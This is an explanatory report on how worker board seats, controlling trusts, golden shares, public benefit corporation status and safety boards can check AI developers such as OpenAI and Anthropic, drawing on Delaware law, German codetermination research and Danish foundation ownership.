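# Worker board seats, controlling trusts, golden shares and safety boards as checks on AI developers

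## What power is being divided inside an AI company, and what pushes against it?

Corporate governance sets the rules for who controls a company: who chooses its leaders, what those leaders may do on their own, and who can replace them. In most companies, shareholders ultimately hold control and also receive the profits. Some frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have instead given part of the control to a guardian, meaning a person or body that has power over the company and the task of protecting its stated purpose, but no share in its profits.

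OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reproduces its early tax filings, which gave its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Anthropic is a for-profit company, but a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in it elects most of its directors. Both companies now need enormous sums of money and sell products in a fast-moving, crowded market. Whether a guardian such as a nonprofit or trust can withstand these pressures depends only partly on company law.

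### Who controls an ordinary company

Many large US companies incorporate in Delaware, wherever their offices are, and Delaware law then governs their internal affairs. OpenAI's and Anthropic's operating companies are both Delaware companies.

The power to elect and remove directors matters more than almost any other power in a company. Shareholders elect the directors, normally with one vote per share. The directors form a board, which under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter manages the company or directs its management. In practice the board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Shareholders do not give orders to managers, so even someone with 60 percent of the votes cannot tell the chief executive to cancel a product. But that person can remove the directors, for any reason or none, and elect others who will give that order.

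Shareholders also vote on a few very large decisions, such as mergers. Delaware's own guide, *The Delaware Way*, says that some major transactions need their consent as well as the board's.

The charter, which Delaware law calls the certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that a company files with the state. It can change many of the default rules and give some of the board's powers to someone else. To amend it, the board ordinarily proposes a change and the holders of a majority of the votes approve it, though a charter can set a higher threshold. Anyone who wants a guardian to last will write it into the charter, but those with the power to amend the charter could still remove it.

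The charter can also divide shares into classes with different rights to votes and profits. Suppose a company issues a million ordinary shares that receive all the dividends, and one special share that receives nothing but elects three of the five directors. The holder of the special share controls the board with no money at stake. Delaware law protects this arrangement, because when a class elects its own directors, only that class can vote to remove them without cause. Founders of technology companies have long used share classes to keep control after selling the rights to most of the profits. Guardians can use the same device. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, describes a class of shares without economic rights through which the trust elects most of the board.

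A stake in a company is a claim on its value, but it doesn't determine who appoints the directors. Depending on the charter, a holder of 26 percent may control everything or nothing. Accounts of AI companies often confuse the stake with control. Gioino, for instance, wrote that OpenAI's nonprofit "ceded 74% control" when its stake in the company fell to 26 percent.

### What directors owe, and to whom

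Directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of loyalty (to put the company's interests before their own) and a duty of care (to inform themselves and decide carefully). Courts rarely second-guess a business decision that meets both, but the law determines whose interests the decision must serve. Delaware judge Cook (2026) restated in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* that directors of ordinary companies must aim at long-term value for shareholders, and may consider workers, customers or the public only as a means to that end.

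Under this rule, a director of an ordinary company who thinks a profitable AI model is dangerous can still vote to delay it on the ground that a disaster would bring lawsuits and regulation. A court would very probably accept that reason. But she cannot vote for the delay while conceding that it will cost shareholders money over the long run.

The public benefit corporation (PBC) removes this obstacle. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Delaware created the form in 2013, and *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, a note by the law firm Weil, counts nearly two dozen PBCs that are publicly traded or about to be. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both PBCs.

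Public benefit corporation (PBC) status requires less than its name suggests. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter does not rank the three interests that directors must balance or set a minimum weight for any of them. Directors satisfy this duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and avoid decisions that no person of sound judgment would approve. They owe no duty to the members of the public the company's purpose is meant to benefit, and only shareholders above a small minimum holding can sue over the balance. The company must report on its purpose every two years, but only to its shareholders, unless its own rules require publication. Leaving PBC status is also fairly easy. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC* (2026) explains that in 2020 Delaware stopped requiring a shareholder supermajority to enter or leave it.

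The case Cook decided in July 2026 illustrates how a PBC can fare under financial pressure. MPower, a PBC that lends to international students, had to show its creditors a cash balance of $17 million by the end of January 2025 and could not raise the money from new investors. Two of its lenders, which already held about a quarter of its shares, offered $20 million. In return, they wanted the right to convert nearly $109 million of existing debt into shares. The conversion price ended up at $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round, and converting would raise their stake to about 85 percent. They also obtained the right to appoint seven directors and a veto over new shares, new debt, mergers, and the hiring and firing of managers.

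A committee of three independent directors approved the deal. Holders of more than half the shares had objected and requested a vote but never got one. Some of them sued, and Cook dismissed the case. In an ordinary company, a court would have looked closely at whether the directors had reasonably sought the best price for shareholders. Cook held that directors of a PBC have no duty to put price first. Cook also held that the shareholders had challenged only the search for a better price and had not alleged that the committee ignored students or the company's purpose.

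He did not decide whether the deal was good for students, because nobody had asked him to, so the ruling is narrow. It still seems to us, as outsiders to the dispute, a fair warning about the PBC form. PBC status gave the directors more freedom, they used it to hand control to the people with the money, and nobody involved had the job of defending the company's purpose.

### Four ways to give someone that job

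Codetermination gives employees a legal right to share control of their company. In Germany, employees elect members of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers but does not run the business. They also elect works councils, which have rights to information, consultation and, on some matters, consent.

A second approach gives voting control to an institution that has no owners. In a foundation-owned company, a self-governing foundation holds a controlling share of the votes. A purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries, can do much the same.

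A golden share has little or no economic value but lets its holder block specified decisions, such as a takeover or a change to the charter. The holder cannot initiate action or replace the managers.

An independent safety board reviews particular decisions, such as the release of a new model, and may have the power to stop them. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has this role. It is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees safety at the company and can halt releases.

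### Four channels of commercial pressure

Each of these arrangements rests on legal rights, and a court would probably uphold most of them. The more serious difficulty is that a guardian can keep all its rights but be unable to bear the consequences of using them. At an AI developer, this pressure comes from investors, suppliers, staff and customers.

**Capital.** Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A company that needs this much money must keep investors willing to supply it, and investors can attach conditions. For example, Gioino reports that the $6.6 billion from OpenAI's late 2024 funding round would turn into debt unless the company restructured to let investors hold shares without a cap on profits. Terms like these make a guardian choose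 between agreeing to a change in the structure and leaving the company short of money, even though they take away none of its power. A guardian that cares about the company's purpose also has its own reasons to keep the company in business.

Investors have less power to press a company that has plenty of cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion even before the listing, so no investor could have forced a concession that month by withholding money. Guardians also don't necessarily deter investors. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that PBC status might lead some investors to value the shares lower, but the shares ended their first day about 17 percent above the offer price, based on figures in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That price is consistent with buyers valuing the guardian,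 but also with their expecting it never to get in their way.

**Chips and cloud computing.** Frontier developers rent most of their computing power and commit to it years ahead. Anthropic's filing of 10 November listed $900.9 billion in compute commitments, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months of the end of September (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Four quarters at that level would bring in slightly less than the amount due, but revenue is growing fast enough that it will probably cover the bill.

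*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic owes much of the money for its computing power whether or not it uses the computers. If a safety board halts a model, the company must keep making these payments without the income the model would have earned. Buying less in advance doesn't solve the problem, because short-term computing power costs considerably more. Anthropic's $5.0 billion bill for short-term computing power was a main reason for its operating loss in the third quarter.

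Some suppliers have a further hold over AI companies. Alphabet and Microsoft sell computing power to Anthropic and also build their own AI models. Anthropic has issued non-voting shares to its strategic business partners, which denies them votes but doesn't reduce the leverage a supplier gets from providing the computers.

AI companies pay their **staff** partly in shares. After OpenAI's restructuring, the Foundation held 26 percent and Microsoft 27 percent, which left 47 percent for employees and other investors together. Gioino does not give the employees' part separately. Even a modest fraction of such a company is a great deal of money for the people who hold it, and a guardian who delays a product or dismisses a popular leader may be cutting into their savings. Even if the board has the legal right to make that decision, employees can respond by leaving for a rival and taking with them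 the ability to build the models. OpenAI's board faced roughly this threat after it dismissed its chief executive in 2023.

Employees do not always push in the same direction, though. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He left Anthropic saying that the laboratories were gambling with people's lives.

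**Rivals.** Herrera and Kahn report that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. The company is trying to move them to fixed multi-year contracts. Demand can shift within months. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144 percent from the first quarter to the second and by 47 percent from the second to the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown in part to customers' dislike of several Anthropic models and a strong new model from OpenAI.

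Of the four channels, competition is the most likely to sway a guardian who doesn't care about money. As Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the reasoning, a company that pauses while the others continue may lose its place at the frontier, and the world will be no safer. A trustee whose only concern is humanity could accept this argument in good faith at every release. The argument is hard to guard against because it is sometimes correct, and rules about conflicts of interest won't cover it.

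The channels also reinforce one another. When a company loses customers, it has less revenue to pay for computing and turns back to investors for money. A falling share price gives staff a reason to look for other jobs.

### Five tests for any guardian

Formal powers still come first, because a guardian without them has nothing for commercial pressure to defeat. Five questions bring out what a guardian really has:

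1. Who appoints the body? Managers who choose their own overseers can choose agreeable ones.
2. What may it decide? Electing directors, vetoing a sale, halting a release and giving advice are very different powers.
3. What does it get to know? A right to stop a dangerous model is worth little to people who learn of the danger from the newspapers.
4. Who can remove or abolish it? This includes anyone who can amend the document that created it.
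5. Who can enforce its duties? Guardians may be captured, or merely passive, and then it matters whether anyone else can take them to court.

Rosenbacke and colleagues arrive at a similar list from the study of institutions: authority, information, independence and time. The five tests leave out time, which belongs with the commercial pressures because a body with every power on paper may have only a weekend to use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues also argue that a power to stop something is only a claim until somebody has used or tested it.

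An ordinary independent director is a board member who has no job at the company and no significant business with it. Shareholders elect her, usually from a list drawn up by the existing board. She can vote on anything that comes before the board, but on a board of nine with everyone present, she needs four colleagues to agree with her. She knows mostly what the managers tell her, and she has much less legal reason to dig further because Delaware law fully protects directors who rely on managers' reports in good faith. The holders of a majority of the votes can remove her at any time without giving a reason, unless directors serve staggered terms, in which case they normally need cause. Shareholders can sue her for disloyalty or carelessness. An outsider harmed by the company's product may have a claim against the company, but cannot enforce her duties as a director.

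The director depends on the shareholders rather than the managers. She is therefore well placed to stop a chief executive from overpaying himself, but in a very weak position to refuse a profitable release that shareholders with most of the votes favour.

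## How does German codetermination work, and what has it changed in companies?

A director whom the employees elect does not need the shareholders' support to keep her seat. German law has put such directors on the boards of large companies for more than seventy years, so economists have had time to study the results. Unlike guardians, worker directors represent people with their own stake in the company, namely their jobs. But their position raises the same question of how much influence a seat gives someone whom the shareholders can outvote.

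A German supervisory board appoints and oversees the managers, sets their pay, can dismiss them, and approves some of the largest decisions, such as investments above an amount that the company's charter often specifies. The managers sit on a separate management board, so worker directors would not run the company even if they held a majority on the supervisory board, though they could then choose the managers.

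### Three laws and three kinds of board

Equal representation began in heavy industry. EPI's *Codetermination and power in the workplace*, a survey published by a US think tank, traces it to an Allied statute of 1948. German industrialists had bankrolled the Nazis and supplied the machinery of two world wars, and the British occupiers wanted to break up their power. The unions had been asking for nationalisation. They liked equal representation enough to drop that demand and press for equal boards across the whole economy, but they never got them. Addison and Schnabel (2009), in *Worker Directors*, set out the rules that resulted instead:

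| Law | Companies covered | Workers' share of seats | Who settles a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Larger coal, iron and steel companies | Half, leaving aside one neutral member | The neutral member |
| 1952, amended 2004 | Companies with 500 to 2,000 employees | One third | No tie arises while shareholders vote together |
| 1976 | Companies with more than 2,000 employees | Half | The chair, who comes from the shareholders' side |

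Under the law for coal and steel companies, a board of 21 has ten shareholder representatives, ten worker representatives and one neutral member. Neither side can win a contested vote without persuading the neutral member or someone from the other side. The worker representatives must also agree to the choice of the labour director, a manager who sits on the management board. Few companies still fall under this law.

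With a third of the seats, workers have far less power. On a nine-seat board they hold three, and the six shareholder representatives can pass anything they agree on. According to EPI, labour groups saw the 1952 law as a defeat and did not think one-third representation counted as shared control.

The 1976 law returned to equal numbers of seats for workers and shareholders, but gave shareholders the tie-breaking vote. The Social Democrats governed in coalition with the business-friendly Free Democrats, who obtained that vote in return for their support. The board has 12 seats in companies with up to 10,000 employees, 16 in companies with up to 20,000, and 20 in larger ones. Unions can nominate outsiders for some of the workers' seats, and one of those seats goes to a managerial employee, who may not side with the other worker representatives.

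The chair holds that vote. The whole board first tries to elect a chair, who needs two thirds of the votes. If no candidate gets them, the shareholder representatives choose the chair alone and the worker representatives choose the deputy. The shareholders can therefore always have a chair of their own.

### How ten votes beat ten

Suppose a company with 25,000 employees wants to sell a fifth of its steel division. On its 20-member supervisory board, the ten shareholder representatives vote for the sale and the ten worker representatives vote against it. A tie is not a majority, so the proposal fails for the moment, and the board votes on it again. If the board is still tied, the chair may cast a second vote and pass the sale by 11 to 10. The deputy chair, a worker representative, has no second vote.

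Workers cannot use a tie in the same way. If their representatives propose keeping an old plant open and every shareholder representative votes against it, the proposal fails 10 to 10 without further action by the chair. To pass it, they need all ten of their own votes and one from a shareholder representative.

The worker representatives can block a proposal only when the shareholder representatives are divided. If one shareholder representative votes with them against the sale, it fails 9 to 11, with no tie to break. If the managerial employee votes with the shareholders instead, the sale passes 11 to 9 on the first vote.

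Something very close to this example happened in May 2024 at Thyssenkrupp, a German industrial group. *Thyssenkrupp board approves partial sale of steel unit to billionaire Kretinsky* (Steitz and Burger, 2024) reports that the labour representatives, who held half the seats, voted against selling 20 percent of the steel division to the energy company of Daniel Kretinsky, a Czech billionaire. The chair, Siegfried Russwurm, used his second vote and the sale went through. According to dpa-AFX (2024), a German news agency, the plan was for the energy company's holding to rise to 50 percent later.

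The steel division is a subsidiary with its own supervisory board, which includes a neutral member. thyssenkrupp Steel's *Frank-Jürgen Weise is a new member of the Supervisory Board* (2024) announced the latest appointment that December. Workers thus have a stronger position in the subsidiary than in the parent. This did not help the workers here, because the parent owned the subsidiary's shares and the parent's board decided to sell them. A check inside a subsidiary may not constrain decisions made by its owner.

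The chair's tie-breaking vote also helped the 1976 law survive in court. Nine companies and 29 employers' associations had challenged the law as an attack on shareholders' property, but the Federal Constitutional Court upheld it in March 1979. Addison and Schnabel explain that the court considered shareholders still protected because the chair could break ties. The court added that property must also serve the public welfare, for example through industrial peace.

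### Works councils decide different things

Besides board seats, codetermination gives employees in any workplace with at least five staff the right to elect a works council, which deals with daily working life. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) lists working hours, leave schedules, monitoring and dismissal procedures among the matters the council decides jointly with the employer.

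The works council has a say before managers install software that records how fast each employee works. A proposal to sell the whole division goes to the supervisory board instead, and the works council has no vote on it. The worker directors on that board typically serve on a works council too, which gives them a source of information about the company besides the managers' reports.

Works councils are voluntary, and most small workplaces don't have one. Equitable Growth's *Labor in the Boardroom* reports that roughly 9 percent of German workplaces have a council, but these are mostly large, so councils cover 42 percent of employees in the west and 35 percent in the east.

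Evidence on the effects of works councils is thin. Weak forms, which only require employers to inform and consult workers, seem to change little. EPI concludes that stronger forms such as Germany's may slightly raise wages, narrow pay differences inside a company and make jobs safer, though this may disadvantage people who do not yet work there. They do not appear to harm companies' performance. EPI is cautious about these findings because few studies can separate the effects of works councils from those of other traits of the companies that tend to have them.

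### What happened when new companies lost their worker directors

Research on board seats faces the same difficulty, because companies with worker directors are larger and older than companies without them and differ in many other ways. An ideal experiment would assign worker directors to companies by lottery. A 1994 German reform came fairly close, and Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) used it in *Labor in the Boardroom*.

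Until 10 August 1994, almost every German stock corporation, however small, had to give workers a third of the seats on its supervisory board. Parliament then abolished the rule for stock corporations that registered on or after that date and had no more than 500 employees. Older ones had to keep their worker directors permanently. This was a last-minute compromise between the government, which wanted to exempt all small stock corporations, and the opposition, which wanted to exempt none. Founders had almost no warning, so they could hardly have timed their registration to suit the new rule.

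The economists compared stock corporations founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after. Their wage sample had 229 of these corporations, all in western Germany. They also followed 12,639 limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect, to check whether companies founded before and after August 1994 differed for some unrelated reason. Among small listed companies, workers held 29 percent of the seats in the older group and about 3 percent in the younger, so the reform had changed who sat on the boards.

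**Wages** hardly moved. The best measure is a company's pay premium, which is how much more it pays than the same people would earn elsewhere. Economists estimate it from workers who change employers. Premiums were between 0.4 and 2.3 percent higher at companies with worker directors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the simpler comparisons, the data rule out an effect above about 4 percent. Pay within these companies was no more equal either. Worker directors also made no measurable difference to how much pay rose with productivity. In companies without them, a 10 percent rise in output per worker went with roughly 0.7 percent higher pay.

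**Investment** was the more contested outcome. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted in 1979 that workers with power over a company would start "eating it up". The theory behind this prediction is called hold-up. Suppose a machine costs €10 million, will earn €12 million and has no resale value. An owner who keeps all the earnings will buy it. If workers can demand a quarter of the earnings once the machine is in place, the owner gets back only €9 million and so won't buy it, which leaves everyone poorer, including the workers.

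Jäger and colleagues found no sign of this. Companies with worker directors had more fixed assets per worker, such as buildings, machines and patents. Converted from logarithms, the estimates range from about 56 to 80 percent more. The difference is so large that its exact size deserves little trust, and the statistical uncertainty is wide, but a large fall in investment is very hard to reconcile with the data.

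The evidence on outsourcing is weaker. In the first version of their study, from November 2019, Jäger and colleagues reported that companies with worker directors produced in-house a larger share of what they sold, about 16 percentage points above the comparison group's 43 percent. This would fit with worker directors protecting their colleagues' jobs from outside contractors. The revised version of August 2020 used a smaller sample linked to social security records, and the effect shrank towards zero. The higher capital stock still appeared in the new sample, but the outsourcing result should probably carry little weight.

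The first version also found that worker representation raised the share of women on the supervisory board by 15 percentage points and cut the share of members with a noble title by more than half. Worker directors evidently brought in people from outside the usual circle, even where they did not affect wages.

These findings cover companies where workers' share of board seats went from zero to a third, and most of those companies were small. Fewer than 7 percent of the stock corporations founded after the reform had reached 500 employees. The study does not show how giving workers half the seats affects a company the size of Thyssenkrupp.

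### The price of near-parity

Gorton and Schmid's *Class Struggle inside the Firm* (2000), an older study of such companies, is much less favorable to codetermination. Gorton and Schmid began with the 250 largest non-financial stock corporations on the main German exchanges from 1989 to 1993 and had 902 yearly observations after exclusions. They tested whether investors paid less for companies in which workers held half the board seats than for those in which workers held a third.

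Gorton and Schmid divided the market value of each company's shares by the book value of its equity. Because companies where workers hold half the board seats are also larger than those where they hold a third, they first attributed as much of the variation as possible to size, then compared the two groups. They found a 26 percent discount for the companies with near-parity boards. On that estimate, a company worth €1 billion with a one-third board would be worth €740 million with a near-parity board. The published version, Gorton and Schmid's *Capital, Labor, and The Firm* (2004), raised the figure to 31 percent.

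The companies with near-parity did not pay higher wages per head, but by Addison and Schnabel's account of the results, they employed about 48 percent more people for a given amount of sales. Gorton and Schmid suggested that workers were using the company as insurance, resisting layoffs in bad times while shareholders bore the cost. Companies with near-parity also carried much more debt. Shareholders seemed to be using the debt to resist, since a company that owes cash to lenders has less for worker representatives to claim.

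Fauver and Fuerst (2006), in *Does good corporate governance include employee representation?*, also studied German companies but came to nearly the opposite view. They argued that employees bring a board first-hand knowledge of how the business works, which makes it harder for managers to serve themselves at the owners' expense. They found such benefits, with the greatest potential in companies whose operations need a lot of coordination, but the benefits did not appear to extend to union representatives. If that is right, it matters who fills the workers' seats as well as how many there are, since an engineer from the plant can tell the board things that a full-time union official may not know.

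### Why the studies disagree

The studies made partly different comparisons. Jäger and colleagues compared no worker seats with a third, while Gorton and Schmid compared a third with half. A moderate share of worker seats could help a company even if a larger share hurts it. From their reading of the literature, Addison and Schnabel suggest that the best share for a company's performance is probably below half.

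The studies also measured different things. Most of the companies in the 1994 study had no traded shares, so it could not include market valuations, and it also lacked data on dividends. A company can have both higher investment and a lower share price if worker directors keep money in the company that shareholders would rather have received. Jäger and colleagues mention this possibility.

Still, there are reasons to doubt that near-parity costs shareholders a quarter of their money. A company with 3,000 employees differs from one with 1,500 in many ways besides its board, and statistical corrections for size may miss some of those differences. When Gorton and Schmid compared each company with its closest peers instead, the discount fell to between 9 and 15 percent. Their data also span German reunification, which may have affected companies with large workforces differently.

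Estimates of the 1976 law's effect on productivity can depend heavily on the method. Felix FitzRoy and Kornelius Kraft compared companies in 1975 and 1983 and estimated that near-parity reduced productivity by just under 20 percent. In 2005 they studied the question again, using 179 manufacturers, several years of data from before and after the law, and a method that allowed for lasting differences between companies. Addison and Schnabel report that FitzRoy and Kraft then revised their finding that the law had harmed productivity.

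Theodor Baums and Bernd Frick examined how share prices responded to 23 court rulings between 1974 and 1995 that extended or restricted near-parity at particular companies. If near-parity destroyed a quarter of a company's value, its share price should have fallen when a court imposed it. Addison and Schnabel report that there was no statistically significant price reaction in either direction. This is not conclusive, because investors may have heard the news before the judgment. Together with the other evidence, it makes a moderate cost more believable than a huge one, but no study has settled how large the cost is.

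### Other countries

Finland introduced a right to worker representation in 1991 for companies with at least 150 employees. Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer compared companies just above and just below that size, before and after the law. Dammann (2024), in *Codetermination’s Moment of Truth*, reports that they found average pay rose by 2.4 to 3.3 percent, or 1.6 to 1.9 percent after adjusting for changes in who worked there. Most of the adjusted estimates were of borderline statistical significance. Jäger and Schoefer describe larger gains in output per worker and no harm to investment or survival. Finnish law lets each company and its workers negotiate the form of representation, and they have tended to agree on sharing information rather than decision-making power.

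EPI lists a 2020 study of Norway by Christine Blandhol and colleagues among those showing zero or slightly positive effects. Jäger and Schoefer add that a study of large French companies, which had to seat worker directors from 2015, had similar results, although French labour relations are much more hostile than German or Finnish ones.

Jäger, Schoefer and Shakked Noy also studied whole economies, using ten major codetermination reforms in 14 European countries between 1960 and 2019. They compared each reforming country with a blend of other countries that had followed a similar path before the reform. They found no significant change in wage growth, productivity growth or workers' share of national income. However, country-level data are noisy and could hide a moderate effect.

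The agreement among these newer results would be somewhat more convincing if unconnected researchers had produced more of them. Jäger and Schoefer worked on the German, Finnish and cross-country studies, though they used different data and designs in each.

### How companies avoid the law

Owners' behavior is also evidence, because they should go to some trouble to avoid having worker directors if those directors cost them a great deal. Gorton and Schmid note that a company can avoid near-parity by outsourcing work to stay below 2,000 employees or by operating as a partnership.

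Since 2004 companies have also been able to become a European company, or SE (from the Latin *Societas Europaea*), a legal form that EU law created for businesses operating across borders. A German company that converts into an SE has to keep the form of codetermination it has at that moment. A company that already has near-parity therefore cannot escape it by converting, but a growing company can avoid a later increase in worker seats. Suppose a company with 1,900 employees, and a third of its board seats held by workers, becomes an SE and then grows to 5,000. An ordinary German company of that size would have to give workers half the seats, while the SE can as a rule stay at a third. A company that converts before it has any worker directors can stay without them.

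The rules on worker representation are looser when an SE is founded through a merger. The employees' negotiators can accept weaker representation than the merging companies had if two thirds of the negotiators, representing two thirds of the workforce, agree.

Addison and Schnabel found that some companies had used these routes, but there was no mass exit from codetermination. The number of companies under the 1976 law fell from a peak of 767 in 2002 to 721 in 2006. Some companies near the threshold had become SEs without worker directors, while the large ones that converted, such as Porsche, BASF and Allianz, had kept equal numbers of worker and shareholder directors. These figures come from the first years of the SE, and the freezing effect builds up slowly as companies grow.

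Other evidence also suggests that most owners do not much mind having worker directors. Jäger and Schoefer report that companies do not seem to cluster just below the sizes at which worker seats become compulsory. German stock corporations from before August 1994 cannot shed their worker directors by registering again. They could try to do so by converting to limited liability companies, which requires at least 75 percent of the shareholders' votes, but Jäger and colleagues found no company that had converted for this purpose.

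The law therefore binds a large, established company tightly and a fast-growing one loosely, provided the founders think about it early enough.

### Harmless, or merely weak?

Small effects can mean that workers used real power without doing damage, or that they had little power to use. The second explanation seems more likely for most worker directors.

Worker directors often say they have little influence. EPI quotes a French director who had not managed to overturn a single vote since joining the board in 1999, and a Finnish director who said, "The employer always has a majority." Fewer than 5 percent of Finnish representatives reported any influence over strategy, investment or outsourcing. Some believed managers settled everything beforehand and brought it to the board as a formality.

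Directors who don't represent workers are mostly content with the arrangement. In a Swedish survey, 61 percent of directors thought worker representation was good for the company and 9 percent thought it was bad. In Germany, 71 percent of executives opposed repeal. Executives probably hold this view both because worker directors tell the board what is happening on the shop floor and because they are easy to outvote, so the board gives up very little by including them.

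Jäger and Schoefer offer two more reasons for the small effects. Many European workplaces already consult their staff informally, so a formal board seat adds less than it would elsewhere. German unions also bargain over wages for whole industries, which leaves worker directors little room to raise pay.

Averages can also hide occasional influence. Most supervisory board votes are unanimous, which may mean that workers gave way or that managers changed the plan before the meeting. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes German board meetings as highly formal because the two sides have already negotiated. EPI finds that worker representatives matter more in recessions, when they sometimes help arrange cuts in pay or hours that prevent layoffs.

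Much of this influence comes from outside the boardroom. In June 2025 the worker representatives at Thyssenkrupp opposed a new contract for the chief executive, Miguel Lopez, so it could pass only with the chair's casting vote. Business Day's *Thyssenkrupp deputy chair to vote against CEO over ‘fundamental mistrust’* (2025) reports a warning from Jürgen Kerner, who was deputy chair of both the supervisory board and IG Metall, Germany's largest union. He said there would be massive resistance if the contract was approved against the workers' wishes, and that strikes were possible unless the steel division got a convincing plan and enough money. The chair can outvote the ten worker directors but can't stop a strike this way, and independent directors and trustees have no comparable means of pressure.

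Worker directors also do better than most on some of the five tests for a guardian. Managers do not choose them, and they receive the same information as the other directors. Their seats come from a statute, so shareholders cannot remove them by amending the charter. But worker directors have limited power to make decisions, so these studies do not prove that a company can give outsiders or employees real control without hurting its performance. EPI also says there is hardly any causal evidence on the strong forms, such as full parity in coal and steel.

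### Do worker directors protect anyone else?

These studies measured effects on owners and workers, but none measured harm to customers, neighbours or the public. For those groups, there are mainly arguments and a few cases.

The optimistic case for worker directors is that employees think further ahead than many shareholders, live near the plants and know what goes on inside them. A worker who handles a dangerous chemical has an obvious reason to want it controlled, and controlling it also protects people who live nearby. Worker directors have a legal duty to the company as a whole, which at least permits them to raise such safety concerns.

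But employees elect the worker representatives, and employees also want the company to sell its products. When safety measures would reduce sales, worker representatives may side with the managers. Evidence on job seekers outside the company suggests that the protection these representatives win can even harm other workers. It can also harm employees abroad, because directors elected only by the home workforce have a good reason to protect jobs at home first. Dammann points out that Coca-Cola, General Electric and Oracle have more staff outside the United States than inside it, while American proposals for worker seats have largely ignored whether employees abroad should vote.

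Volkswagen is the strongest evidence against the hope that worker directors will prevent corporate misconduct. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. Volkswagen soon acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software. Employee representatives held ten of the twenty seats on its supervisory board throughout the years it sold these cars. Labour was, if anything, stronger at Volkswagen than at other German companies, partly because of a special law, the Volkswagen Act.

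This does not show that the worker directors knew. The ten shareholder directors did not stop the fraud either, and a supervisory board depends heavily on what the management board tells it. The worker directors' own information comes through works councils, which deal with shifts, pay and dismissals, so there is no strong reason to expect it to include news of engine software. The first-hand knowledge that Fauver and Fuerst describe helps a board only with things that the elected representatives, or people willing to talk to them, have seen.

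If a worker director had learned of the diesel fraud, speaking up early would have protected the public and saved the company tens of billions of euros. At the time, though, it would have looked like a threat to diesel sales and to the jobs of the people who had elected her. Some directors would have spoken up anyway, but nothing in the board's structure rewarded it. The scandal shows that giving employees half the seats on a board does not guarantee protection for people outside the company. It cannot show how often worker directors prevent fraud, because a fraud stopped in time rarely becomes known.

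The workers' influence was easier to see inside the company. In 2016, the year after the scandal broke, Volkswagen planned to cut 23,000 jobs in Germany, which INSEAD Knowledge describes as the most radical reduction in the company's history. The plan included early retirement packages, a promise to close no German plant, and a ban on forced layoffs until at least 2025.

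## Do companies controlled by foundations or trusts behave differently?

Volkswagen's worker directors answered to employees who wanted the company to sell cars, but a foundation's directors usually choose their own successors. A foundation has no owners or members, and no investor in the company can remove its directors. A foundation that controls a company could therefore refuse profitable business that owners or employees would demand.

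Foundations control Denmark's three largest companies: the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the shipping group A. P. Møller-Mærsk and the brewer Carlsberg. Thomsen, a Copenhagen economist who has done much of the research on foundation ownership, estimates that foundation-owned companies account for 5 percent of Danish employment, half of the country's research and development, and 70 percent of its stock market value. Yet economic theory predicts that such companies will do badly. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen 2018) explains that their directors gain nothing from higher profits, no buyer can take over the company and dismiss poor managers, and the foundation's board answers essentially to itself.

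### How a foundation controls a company

Typically, a founder nearing the end of a career gives a controlling block of shares to a new foundation. Danish law makes the gift irrevocable. The founder also writes the foundation's charter, and its purposes are usually to keep the company going and to give surplus money to charity. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) quotes the Hempel Foundation's charter as typical. That charter puts the continuation and development of the Hempel companies first, and allows gifts to good causes only "in so far as this purpose is fulfilled".

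The foundation's board elects the company's board, which appoints the managers. Most foundations also want to approve the overall strategy and the choice of chief executive. Foundation boards generally fill their own vacancies, but the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation, which has controlled the brewery since 1882. Thomsen reports that having outsiders appoint the foundation's board has made no measurable difference to companies' performance.

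A foundation can keep control without owning most of the company. Suppose a company has 20 million A shares with ten votes each and 80 million B shares with one vote each. A foundation that keeps all the A shares has 71 percent of the votes but only 20 percent of the capital. In Sweden, the Wallenberg family's foundations have 23 percent of the capital in the investment company Investor AB but more than half the votes.

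A charitable foundation owns nearly all the capital of the German engineering group Bosch but has no votes. A separate body with hardly any capital holds nearly all the votes. Tax law is the likely reason. Thomsen explains that Baden-Württemberg, Bosch's home state, exempts a charity from tax only if it stays out of managing the companies it owns. Because of the separation of votes and capital, the people who control Bosch are not responsible for funding a charity from its profits.

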